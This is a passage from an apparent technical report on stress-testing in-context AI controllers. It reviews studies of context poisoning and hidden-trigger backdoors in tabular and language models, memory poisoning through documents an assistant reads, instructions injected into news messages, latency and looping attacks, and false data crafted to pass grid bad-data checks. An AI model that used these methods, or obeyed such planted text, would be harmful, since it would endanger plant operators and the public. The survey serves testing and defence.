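The simplest test on a realistic model is to flip labels and measure accuracy. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two tabular models of the type described earlier, which had to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. The context held 2,000 labelled rows, and the researchers relabelled some malicious ones as harmless. At a poisoning level of 5% on the first of two datasets, both models still classified more than 99% of the test rows correctly. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy fell to 98.9% and TabICL's to 88.2%, with wide variation across TabICL's five trials.

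An attacker who cares about only one situation can concentrate the damage there. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this kind of attack on 30 datasets, one of them about electrical grids. The attacker knows a row that the model will have to classify and overwrites one to five of the context's rows, of which there were up to 2,400, with exact copies of it that carry the wrong label. The table gives the average share of previously correct predictions that became wrong.

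| Wrongly labelled copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

On the electrical-grid data, one mislabeled copy flipped 70% of TabICL's predictions and 73% of TabPFN's, and two copies flipped all of them. The attack was weaker on other datasets, and on one about pulsars a single copy flipped nothing. As a control, the study placed the same copies in the same positions with the true label, which flipped only one prediction across all datasets, models and budgets. The damage therefore came from the wrong label rather than the duplication.

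TabPFN decides by a weighted vote among the rows in its context, so Alparslan could see how a single false copy changed a prediction. When one copy flipped a prediction, it held only 31% of the vote on average. Genuine rows of the wrong class held another 45%, about four times their share without the attack, because the false copy had increased their weight. Conflicting evidence could protect a prediction, though. In 17 cases the context already contained a genuine duplicate with the right label, and a single false copy never flipped any of those predictions.

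The attack barely affected the models' performance on other rows, so a monitor that tracks overall accuracy would not detect it. A search for exact duplicates of the query would find every false row in this study, but it would miss a row that only resembles the query.

These were one-off classifications, so the result may not carry over directly to a controller. A controller's query state is a set of sensor readings, which an attacker can seldom predict exactly. Prediction is easier when a process holds a steady temperature for hours or repeats the same cycle every day. An attacker who can also falsify readings could steer the query state towards a row planted earlier. For a controller like TabQL, the planted row would pair a common state with a bad action and an inflated value. A tester should try near-copies at several distances from the query state. The tests should also run in closed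 loop, because a hundred wrong heater settings in a row could do harm even if a single one may not.

### How much of the damage is particular to in-context learning

Any model that learns from data will learn from bad data, so a tester who wants to know what in-context learning adds has to train a conventional model on the same corrupted rows and compare how much accuracy each loses. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. The table shows average accuracy over 49 datasets for XGBoost and an older version of TabPFN, with the change from the clean result in percentage points.

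| Change to the context | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Extra noisy rows | 84.5% (−0.9) | 82.1% (−0.7) |
| Flipped labels on rows near the class boundary | 84.3% (−1.1) | 81.9% (−0.9) |
| Flipped labels on the most central rows | 82.8% (−2.6) | 78.2% (−4.6) |
| Values replaced by their rank within the column | 75.6% (−9.8) | 73.7% (−9.1) |

TabPFN remains more accurate than XGBoost in every row, but it also started higher, so comparing their drops in accuracy is fairer. By that measure, most of the damage is not specific to in-context learning, because XGBoost lost almost as much as TabPFN in three of the four attacks and considerably more when the attacker flipped the labels of central rows.

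However, the choice of comparison model matters. Biloš and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the corrupted rows, and the two attacks at the bottom of the table harmed it substantially less than they harmed TabPFN and TabICL. Both attacks exploit how TabPFN and TabICL judge which rows are similar. A third tabular foundation model, Mitra, lost only 0.4 points when ranks replaced values, because it first converts values to a similar form.

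Alparslan also found that how vulnerable the in-context models looked depended on which methods they were compared with. One wrongly labelled copy flipped 98.7% of predictions for a random forest (another method based on decision trees), 52% for CatBoost (a relative of XGBoost), and 1.8% for logistic regression (a simple linear method that was also less accurate to begin with). The in-context models fell in the middle of this range.

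In the study by Nassiri and colleagues, XGBoost kept its accuracy of 99.8% at every level of poisoning, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, so it never saw the flipped labels. The result confirms that the attack works through the context, but it doesn't show that XGBoost would have resisted the same rows if it had been trained on them.

In-context learning differs from conventional training in how soon poisoned data can take effect. A poisoned row reaches a conventional model only when someone retrains it, often after checking the data. Alparslan points out that when software rebuilds the context from live records, the row takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. A controller could then behave badly for a few steps, after which its context would look clean. A test harness should therefore save the full context at every step, because otherwise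 the tester may see a crash and have no record of its cause.

### Choosing which true examples appear

Some attackers can influence which records enter the context, for example by controlling the program that retrieves past cases, but can't alter the records themselves. Nassiri and colleagues simulated one such attacker, who filled up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that lay unusually close to the opposite class. The attack did no systematic harm. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 fell from 99.8% to 99.6% on the first dataset and TabICL stayed above 99.6%, and results on the hardest test rows showed no steady decline.

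This was only one selection strategy, and both tasks were so easy that the models made hardly any errors. The attacker could also choose at most 20% of the context, with the rest sampled randomly, and wasn't targeting a particular query. In the classification theory, the context hijackers filled the whole context and targeted a particular query, which may explain why true examples did so much harm there.

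An attacker can mislead a learner just by selecting which true records it sees, as in the heating case. Suppose the right output is always $y = 2x$, and the attacker selects ten records in which the room was half a degree too cold, so that $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$. The mean of $xy$ is then 0.5, and for a room one degree too cold the controller predicts 0.5 instead of 2. The prediction is wrong because this learner assumes that inputs have a certain typical size, and the attacker has picked unusually small ones. For a real controller, the tester could fill the context with records from a single season, load or operating mode and then run the system in another. The tester should compare the result with that from the same number of randomly selected records.

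### Demonstrations with a hidden trigger

Research on poisoned demonstrations for language models goes back at least to 2023. Anwar and colleagues recount that Qiang, Zhou and Zhu added adversarial text to demonstrations that year and made language models produce outputs of the attacker's choosing. They needed access to the model's weights to find that text. Later attacks don't need this access, and some, called backdoors, stay dormant until a particular cue, the trigger, appears.

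*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies backdoor attacks to robots for which a language model reads a few demonstrations and writes a short program to run. The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and poisoned half of the demonstrations. The backdoor had two triggers. An ordinary word in the user's request led the model to include a faulty function in the program, and the fault took effect only when a certain object appeared in the robot's camera view.

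In a simulated household, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of triggered cases, while 7.5% of programs contained the fault without the trigger word. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the figures were 83.3% and 6.7%. Performance without triggers barely changed, but it was already poor in the household, where the robot completed 18% of tasks before the attack and 16% after it.

The researchers then drove real vehicles in closed test areas. Across three driving tasks, a small laboratory car failed in 20% to 25% of runs without the visual trigger and in 90% to 100% of runs with it, over 20 runs of each kind. In obstacle avoidance, the trigger raised the failure rate from 25% to 90%. A full-sized autonomous vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the trigger and in none of ten without it.

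These results depend on the strong assumption that the attacker has already installed harmful code inside a function with an innocent name. The poisoned demonstrations only had to make the model call that function. Someone who can install code on a vehicle may have easier ways to crash it. The same assumption affects the defence results. Five developers who inspected 20 of the programs found nothing suspicious when the function's contents were hidden, but they found 65% of the faults when they could read all the code. In another task, adding up to eight clean demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate only from 95% to 81%.

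Two years later, Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor in tabular models through the context alone. They altered 10 of the 2,000 rows by setting a few features to a fixed, extreme value and labelling the rows harmless. When malicious traffic in the first dataset later carried the same values, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of it as harmless and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. With 40 poisoned rows, both figures reached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed close to its level without poisoning, even when a fifth of the rows were poisoned.

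The trigger values in this test were ten standard deviations above the average, so a range check would catch them in most plants. A tester should repeat the attack with triggers inside the normal operating range, such as an unusual but permitted combination of valve positions. The tester also needs four runs to interpret the outcome, using clean and poisoned contexts, each with and without the trigger. If the trigger causes failures even when the context is clean, the controller is sensitive to odd readings, and the poisoned rows may contribute little to the failures.

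### Poisoned long-term memory

Demonstrations usually serve one task, while long-term memory carries notes between sessions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a false note without access to the memory. The attacker controls only a document that an assistant reads for its user. The document leads the assistant to store a false fact about the user, which may influence its behaviour in a later conversation where the document is absent.

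Such an attack has to succeed at three stages, so its overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately for six models. The table shows results for three of the models when false notes were meant to change the actions of an assistant that can use software tools. In these runs, a separate program decided what to store, and the later task was related to the note. The last column is the product of the other three.

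| Model | Written | Retrieved once written | Used once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | about 63% |

The reported end-to-end rates for the six models range from 3% to 66%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the pattern in the results is still useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely let false notes into memory, which protected it even though it acted on 60% of those it was shown in the third stage. The third-stage result alone would therefore make it look easier to attack than it was. An attacker who found another way to write to memory, for instance by breaking into the database, would bypass this protection.

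The software around the model mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of these false notes when it managed its own memory, roughly twice as many as when a separate program did. It also stored a smaller share in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini. A memory result from one product therefore may not hold for a controller that uses the same model with different memory software.

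Defences looked better against a fixed attack than an adaptive one. Kimi-K2.6 stored 95% of false notes about user preferences and behaviour before an automatically refined warning was added to its instructions, and 6.2% afterwards. An attack adapted to the defended instructions raised the share to 64.6%.

All of this evidence comes from assistants, whose memories fill up differently from those of controllers. In the later drone design by Emami and colleagues, an attacker who captured a sensor could make a good decision look bad and so plant a false lesson in the mission summary. The three stages still apply, and the tester needs separate counts of how often the false lesson enters the summary, how often the software retrieves it in a later flight, and how often it changes an action.

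The result will depend on which later situations are tested. In the assistant study, the memory software retrieved 94% to 98% of the false notes when the later task was related to them, but only 13% to 18% when it wasn't. Controllers that look up records resembling the present state would probably show the same pattern. A false lesson about landing in strong wind with a low battery could go unused through weeks of calm flights and then be retrieved when the drone has the least room for error. Random test flights would seldom reach that state, so the tester has to start some runs there, both with and without the false note in memory.

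## Attacks on live data and response time

An attacker who can't alter the demonstrations or the memory may still control a sensor and use it to falsify the query state, which corrupts the controller's current decision. If the context is fixed, later decisions are unaffected once the attack stops, because they use true readings and sound examples. But if the controller logs its results, it also stores the false reading and learns from it, so the attack can affect later decisions, as poisoning the context does.

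### How a false reading becomes a false lesson

In a constructed case, a controller holds a room at 20 °C. The room loses 2 degrees per step, and each unit of heat adds 1 degree. The controller knows the heat loss but has to learn the heater's strength from its log. For each logged step, it computes

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{reported rise in temperature} + 2}{\text{heat supplied}}$$

and averages the results. The log starts with one true record, which gives a strength of 1. The controller then supplies $(22 - \text{reported temperature})/\text{strength}$ units of heat, which should bring the room to 20 degrees. The attacker falsifies a single reading, at step 1.

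| Step | True temperature | Reported temperature | Learned strength | Heat supplied | Correct heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2 |

At step 1, the controller overheats the room. At step 2, it reads the true temperature and correctly turns the heater off, but the log contains an apparent rise from 18 to 22 degrees on 4 units of heat. That record implies a heater strength of 1.5, which raises the average estimate to 1.25. At step 3, the room is back at 20 degrees and the reading is correct, but the controller supplies too little heat because it overestimates the heater's strength.

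Two more runs would separate these effects. In the first, the controller would act on the false value but the log would record the true one, so the room would overheat once and the controller would learn nothing false. In the second, the controller would act on the true value but the log would record the false one, so the learned strength would rise to 1.5 and the controller would underheat the room from step 2 onward.

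If the sensor has a constant error and always reads 2 degrees low, the room settles at 22 degrees, but the learned strength stays correct because the error cancels out when the temperature rise is calculated. The log then looks consistent. Testers should try both brief and constant errors, since the one that does more harm to the temperature may have less effect on what the controller learns.

### Small changes to a driving model's input

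Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, measured how far small false values could shift a language model's output. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, on 100,000 scenes from drone recordings of German highways. The input describes each scene in text, including the lanes, the car's recent motion, and the speeds and distances of the nearest vehicles. The model predicts the car's position over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes.

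The attacker could change one number describing one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed or distance, by up to 10% and within physical limits. A car travelling at 85 km/h could appear to be travelling at anywhere from about 77 to 93 km/h. A search program tried five candidate changes at a time for about ten rounds and kept those that increased the prediction error. This required access to the model's answers but not its weights.

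The table gives the results for 1,000 scenes. The lane-change score is F1, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Position error at 4 seconds, clean → attacked | Lane-change score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.70 → 0.90 m | 92 → 81 |
| 13B, less fine-tuning | 0.71 → 0.75 m | 90 → 84 |
| 13B, writes out its reasoning | 0.69 → 0.77 m | 95 → 88 |
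| 7B | 0.88 → 0.89 m | 87 → 80 |

With changes limited to 10%, the attack raised the main model's position error by 29%. Random changes within the same limit had no clear effect, so the damage came from the attacker's choice of what to change. With a 30% limit, the error reached 1.13 metres and the lane-change score fell to 72.

The larger model lost more performance than the smaller one when attacked, which Wang and Liu see as a possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But their performance under attack was almost equal, so an operator would gain nothing by choosing the smaller model. The version that writes out its reasoning did better under attack than either, but it takes longer to answer, which gives an attacker more delay to exploit.

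Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Random changes reduced the error along the road from 0.78 to 0.66 metres, a bigger shift than the attack caused in the same error. The attack's effect on the sideways error is more convincing. That error rose from 0.62 to 0.93 metres, and it matters more for keeping a car in its lane.

These results apply only partly to in-context controllers, because the model had learned the task through fine-tuning and the test was open-loop. The search also scored each candidate against the path the car actually took, which an attacker on the road couldn't know in advance. The study is therefore best read as a measure of how sensitive such a model can be to one false number.

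### What makes a false reading plausible

A limit on each number doesn't make the whole input plausible. If the car ahead appears to be going 8.5 km/h faster than it is, the reported gap should widen by an extra 2.4 metres every second. Software that compares successive gaps would detect the mismatch within a few seconds, unless the attacker falsified the gap as well. The highway scenes included only one snapshot of the neighbouring vehicles, so this check was impossible.

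Power grids have a well-developed version of this check. A program called a state estimator combines many meter readings $z$ into one estimate $\hat{x}$ of the grid's condition. It uses a matrix $H$ that gives the readings each condition should produce. The bad-data check then looks at the residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$, which is the disagreement left between the meters and the estimate. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) describes how an attacker can get past it by adding false values of the form $Hc$. The estimate shifts by $c$, and the residual stays the same:

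$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r.$$

Suppose meters at the two ends of a short power line both read 50 megawatts. If an attacker raises one reading to 60, the estimated flow becomes 55, and each reading differs from it by 5. Raising both readings to 60 moves the estimate to 60, which matches both meters. Such an attack can lead operators to run the wrong generators, keep protective relays from acting, or hide a developing fault.

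The attacker needs access to the right meters, though, and some knowledge of $H$. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can write to only some of the sensors and has no internal data about the grid. The false values still have to agree with the readings the attacker can't change. Larger changes tend to have more effect but are easier to detect. The share of attacks that evade detection is a poor measure of danger by itself, because an attacker can evade every check by changing almost nothing. For an in-context controller, the tester should report both the physical effect and the detection rate at each size of change.

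### Bad data in the form of text

Language models also accept bad data that no state estimator would process. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) is an early description of this threat. The paper's attacker can alter public messages before they reach the model and knows roughly what the model is for, but can't see its answers. In the test, models classified 423 news messages by whether they reported an incident at a renewable-energy site. The attacker added instructions to the messages on how to answer.

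GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.8% to between 43% and 52%, depending on the attacker's aim. These figures understate the harm. When the attacker wanted every answer to be "no", all five models missed every incident but still scored 52.2%, because 52.2% of the messages had no incident to report.

The "bad data" in this study consisted of instructions, which require a different defence from false measurements. A field that accepts only numbers within a set range would reject the added text but accept a false temperature of 18 degrees if it fell within that range. A test plan that mentions "bad data injection" should state whether it covers added instructions, false measurements or both.

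Later grid research has mostly studied the two halves of the problem separately. *GenAI-FDIA* and the study of the weaker attacker use generative models to produce false measurements, but they target conventional state estimators. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) uses language models for defense, fine-tuning them to tell false data from real faults in the readings of relays that protect transformers. None of the three shows how an in-context controller would act on false measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), which cites the 2024 study, examines safety gates for AI agents on distribution grids. False telemetry can deceive safeguards as well.

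### Making the controller late

A correct action can still cause an accident if it arrives too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the term latency attack for an input that increases a model's computing time, energy use or response time. The answer may stay correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack.

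Language models are vulnerable to attacks that slow their responses because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they produce an end marker. An input that delays the marker or draws the model into repetition makes the answer longer, so it takes more time to finish. Attacks can also make reasoning models work longer before they answer. In one attack that Gu and colleagues review, unrelated problems planted in public content made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, while their answers remained correct.

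Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, applied this idea to driving video. They made a small image patch that causes a model to give a very long reply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the driver needs to take over. Making the patch required the model's weights, but the same patch then worked on video the attacker had never seen. On one driving dataset, Qwen3-VL's average reply grew from 2 tokens to 395, and its response time from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds. The response time therefore increased about 97-fold. Tang and colleagues call it a 15-fold increase, but 15 is roughly the number of seconds added.

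They judge safety by whether the driver still has time to react:

$$\tau_{\text{model}} < T_{\text{total}} - 2.72 \text{ seconds},$$

where $\tau_{\text{model}}$ is the model's response time, $T_{\text{total}}$ is the longest delay the situation allows, and 2.72 seconds is the time a driver needs to regain control. If a hazard allows 5 seconds, the model has 2.28. The unattacked model meets that limit easily, and the attacked one misses it by more than 13 seconds.

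Delays also accumulate in this design because the system must finish each request before starting the next. With one request per second and 15.57 seconds per reply, the third reply would arrive almost 45 seconds after its request. The test used recorded video streams and didn't control a vehicle, so it measured missed time limits rather than crashes.

The model could write up to 512 tokens, far more than a yes-or-no answer needs. At the speed measured under attack, a cap of 10 tokens would have kept the response to about half a second. Gu and colleagues stress that only a limit enforced by the software guarantees this, since a model told to be brief can still write a long reply. But a cap may cut the reply off before it contains a usable answer, so the system needs a fallback.

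Attacks can also delay agents by keeping them working on a finished task. Many agents work in a loop of reasoning and tool use and decide for themselves when to stop. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in the material that agents retrieve to make them judge finished work incomplete. Across eight agents and 60 general tasks, the number of steps rose 3.57-fold on average and up to 25-fold. Attack texts written for each task but not adapted to the agent raised the number of steps 2.33-fold.

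Tasks with a checkable answer were harder to prolong. One kind of attack text lengthened technology tasks 3.6-fold but mathematics tasks only 1.7-fold. The tools were simulated and no agent controlled a machine, so the figures don't transfer directly to a plant. A controller that produces one action per reading has no deliberation loop to exploit, but one that consults several roles or tools before acting may have one. The designer of such a controller can limit the risk by using ordinary software to end the deliberation.

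### A late decision at 20 metres per second

The size of a slowdown is a poor measure of danger unless the tester relates it to the machine's speed and control timing. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, and its controller should issue a new action every 200 milliseconds. A decision normally takes 120 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 2.4 metres. An attack lengthens the decision to 600 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 12 metres. The resulting action is based on a state that is three control periods old.

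Part of the decision time usually goes on reading sensors and sending commands, which the attack doesn't slow. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for steps that run one after another. If the whole decision normally takes time $T$, the model accounts for a share $f$ of it, and the attack multiplies the model's time by $A$, the controller misses its deadline $D$ when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

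Here the deadline $D$ is 200 milliseconds and the decision time $T$ is 120. If the model takes 80% of the decision time, slowing it by a factor of about 1.8 is enough to miss the deadline. If it takes 20%, the factor is about 4.3. An attack that makes a model twice as slow could therefore be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another that runs the same model.

The outcome also depends on what the software does with readings that arrive while the model is busy. If they wait in a queue, the delay grows with every decision, but it stays constant if the controller discards all but the newest reading.

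| Decision under attack | Age of the reading if readings queue | Age if the controller takes the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 ms (12 m) | 600 ms (12 m) |
| 2 | 1,000 ms (20 m) | 600 ms (12 m) |
| 3 | 1,400 ms (28 m) | 600 ms (12 m) |

A test of this vehicle has to specify the deadline, the queueing rule and the fallback action, which is what the vehicle does when the deadline passes without an answer. It also has to state whether the simulator pauses while the model computes each decision. If it does, the vehicle doesn't move during that time, and a delay attack can't do any harm. Berman and colleagues sensibly paused the simulator because they wanted to measure skill, but pausing would make a controller look immune to delay.

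The fallback can change the result as much as the attack does. If the vehicle repeats its last action until a new one arrives, it covers 8 metres beyond the deadline with outdated steering. If it starts to brake at the deadline, it has travelled 4 metres since the reading, but it may be stopping in a fast lane. Gu and colleagues cite a closed-loop driving test in which an attack on object-tracking software led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. They note that in a system with a safe stop, a similar delay would have caused a loss of service instead of a collision.

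An attacker may want to cause a loss of service by making a robot stop. The survey describes an attack in which short, safety-related phrases on a robot's audio channel triggered a protective halt in up to 98.3% of cases. In another, a single altered image made robot models stop acting in 76.2% of cases on average. Neither attack was shown to increase computing time, so a monitor that checks only response time could miss both. The tester should count unnecessary stops separately from missed deadlines.

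Delays can also mislead a controller that learns from its log. Suppose the software records how the vehicle moves in the 200 milliseconds after it sends each command. If an attack delays a steering command beyond that window, the log pairs the command with no change in direction. The controller may then underestimate the effect of steering and turn too sharply next time, even though every sensor reading was correct. The log should therefore record when each reading was taken and when each action took effect.

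### After the attack stops

A trial that stops when the attack stops can miss much of the damage. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They placed an adversarial patch in the simulated camera images, removed it after it had affected the robot for two seconds, and let the same policy continue. The robot had as many steps left as it would have had without the attack.

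A low recovery rate could have had simpler causes, such as the patch blocking part of the view or pushing the arm off course. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the attack with a patch of random content and with random action errors of the same size, whose direction either kept changing or stayed constant. The table shows how often the robot went on to complete its task in two sets of ten tasks.

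| Condition during the two seconds | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Same-size errors, constant direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Same-size errors, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| No interference | 100% | 100% |

The attack put the robot in positions from which it struggled to finish the task, and neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction explains this. Every failed run ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace, so some of the runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit. The study tested one type of patch, applied digitally in simulation.

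Acting early made a large difference. On LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered in 70.7% of runs when the patch disappeared after 0.4 seconds. In a separate test, the patch stayed in view and the researchers switched to a version of the policy trained to cope with it. That version completed 47.4% of tasks when it took over after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. A defence that detects every attack may still fail if it takes two seconds to respond.

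This robot's policy didn't learn during the trial, so the lasting damage came from the physical situation. In an in-context controller, damage can also persist in the context, as it did in the heated room. The tester can separate the two by saving the state of the whole system when the attack ends and starting three runs from it. The first keeps the physical state but restores a clean context, the second keeps the altered context but restores a normal physical state, and the third keeps both.

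Those comparisons work only if the saved state is complete. Wu and colleagues found that their simulator's standard snapshot left out some data, including the gripper's internal command, and that this was enough to change what the robot did next. They accepted a snapshot only if an unaltered replay produced the same actions and result. For an in-context controller, the snapshot must also include the context, any stored memory, and pending requests.

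The length of a trial should depend partly on how long false records stay in the controller's memory. A controller that keeps its last 50 records and adds one every 200 milliseconds takes 10 seconds to push out the last false one. Records made during those 10 seconds may contain the results of bad decisions, so the trial should run well beyond that point. If the controller also writes summaries or long-term notes, a false lesson can remain in them after the original record is gone, so the tester should check them before ending the trial.

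## Measuring harm in closed loop

A closed-loop trial produces a record of hundreds or thousands of steps, which the tester has to summarise in a few numbers. The attack success rate is a poor summary by itself because a trial that briefly reaches the limit and one that wrecks the machine each count as one success. It also doesn't show how soon the harm occurred, how long it lasted or whether the controller still did its job.

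### The measures and their formulas

In the table below, $x_i(t)$ is the true value of the hazardous quantity, such as a temperature, in run $i$, and $b$ is the limit fixed before the test. Each of the $n$ attacked runs has a matching clean run with the same starting state and the same random events. The attack starts at $t_0$ and stops at $t_1$. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

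| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | How often does the system cross the limit? | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\max_t x_i(t) > b]$ |
| Excess loss | How much harm did the attack add? | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (L_i^{\text{attacked}} - L_i^{\text{clean}})$ |
| Regret | How far is the controller from the best possible run? | $\sum_t r^*(t) - \sum_t r(t)$ |
| Time to first violation | How long does anyone have to step in? | $\min\{t \ge t_0 : x_i(t) > b\} - t_0$ |
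| Depth | How far past the limit does the system go? | $\max_t\,(x_i(t) - b)$, or 0 if negative |
| Duration | How long does it stay there? | $\Delta t \sum_t \mathbf{1}[x_i(t) > b]$ |
| Recovery time | How soon after the attack is the system safe again? | smallest $d \ge 0$ with $x_i(t) \le b$ from $t_1 + d$ until $t_1 + d + \beta$ |
| Missed deadlines | How often is a decision late? | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\tau_k > D]$ |
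| Useful work | How much of the job still gets done? | $W^{\text{attacked}} / W^{\text{clean}}$ |

Here $L_i$ is the loss in a run, for example the cost of repairs. The reward at each step is $r(t)$, and $r^*(t)$ is the reward in the best possible run from the same start. A step lasts $\Delta t$, and $\beta$ is how long the system must stay within the limit before the tester calls it recovered. The controller makes $K$ decisions, decision $k$ takes time $\tau_k$, and the deadline is $D$. $W$ is the work done, such as kilometres driven or readings delivered.

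### Equal success rates, unequal harm

Suppose a tester runs a plant controller 100 times under each of two attacks, and each attack causes a violation in 20 runs. Each violation under attack A does 1 unit of harm, say an hour of repairs, and each violation under attack B does 10 units. The matching runs without an attack include two violations of 1 unit each.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
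| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Total loss, attacked runs | 20 | 200 |
| Total loss, clean runs | 2 | 2 |
| Mean excess loss per run | 0.18 | 1.98 |

Attacks A and B succeed equally often, but B does eleven times as much additional harm. An operator who ranked them by success rate would have no reason to defend against B first.

The mean can mislead too. A third attack that causes a single violation with a loss of 20 units also has a mean excess loss of 0.18, but most operators would fear it more than attack A. The average loss in the worst five runs separates the two, at 1 unit for attack A and 4 for the third attack.

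Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report a similar result in *When and How Severely* for Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation of each decision and predicts the car's path. They added noise and fog to the model's camera images and changed their brightness, then sorted the cases in which the explanation changed into six groups by how far the path moved. Heavy noise and brightening moved the path by similar amounts on average, but 7.5% of the noise cases fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 4.9% of the brightening cases.

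They also found that the model's failures weren't mildest in the situations where it tolerated the most noise. At stop signals, the average path error stayed within 15% of its clean value up to the strongest noise tested, while in lane keeping it exceeded that margin sooner. But when the explanation did change, 11.8% of the stop-signal cases were in the most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. This is probably because switching between stopping and proceeding moves the path a long way, whereas poor lane keeping usually means a small drift. The test was open-loop, with no attacker and no record of collisions, so the severity groups are a proxy for real harm.

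Violation rates also depend on how long the runs last. If an attack gives a car a 1% chance of a collision each minute, about 10% of ten-minute runs will include a collision, and about 45% of hour-long runs. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of a driving controller, reports collisions per 1,000 steps and per kilometre, which removes this effect. An attack can still change one of these rates and not the other. If it halves the car's speed but leaves collisions per step unchanged, collisions per kilometre double.

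### Choosing attacks by severity

Testers usually try many attacks and keep the best, so the measure they use to choose affects what they find. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, tested this on language-model agents that use software tools and keep notes in long-term memory. The attacker changes a stored note, such as one listing which refunds need a supervisor's approval. The loss is the fraction of a later task's checks that the agent fails.

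The researchers ran each task with the altered note and with the original, and averaged the difference:

$$\text{CMR} = \mathbb{E}\big[L^{\text{edited}} - L^{\text{clean}}\big].$$

They call this counterfactual memory regret. Despite the name, it is a kind of excess loss, because it compares the attacked run with a clean run rather than with the best possible one. They also removed the altered text from the agent's other inputs before the later task, to make sure any difference came through the memory.

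In one experiment, the attacker had to pick from a fixed set of plausible edits. The table compares three ways of choosing among them, each scored on fresh runs.

| How the attacker picked the edit | Attack success rate | Loss gap (CMR) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| By success rate | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| By loss gap | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Choosing edits by success rate raised that rate by 17.8 percentage points over random choice but raised the loss gap by only 0.013. Choosing them by severity raised the gap by 0.100 and kept most of the gain in success rate. A tester who searched only for the highest success rate would have missed the most harmful edits. The size of the effect is less certain because Zou and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison. The gap was also large to begin with, which left little room for it to grow.

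A success rate can even suggest harm where the average effect is beneficial. Writing $\Delta$ for the loss in the edited run minus the loss in the clean run, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = P(\Delta > 0)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \Delta > 0] \;-\; P(\Delta < 0)\,\mathbb{E}[-\Delta \mid \Delta < 0].$$

The success rate in this study counts tasks that the agent completed with clean memory and failed after the attack. It excludes tasks that went better after the attack, which are the second part of the formula. DrunkAgent, an older attack designed for recommendation systems, had a success rate of 10.6% in one setting but lowered the average loss by 0.136.

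Excess loss measures harm only as well as the underlying loss does. In one task, the agent had to email a client a summary with a file attached, and three equally weighted checks covered the recipient, the summary and the attachment. The altered memory made the agent email the wrong person, which gave a loss of one third. Forgetting the attachment would have given the same loss, though sending a client's file to a stranger is usually worse. On a physical system, the tester should use the hazard analysis to weight the checks before seeing any results.

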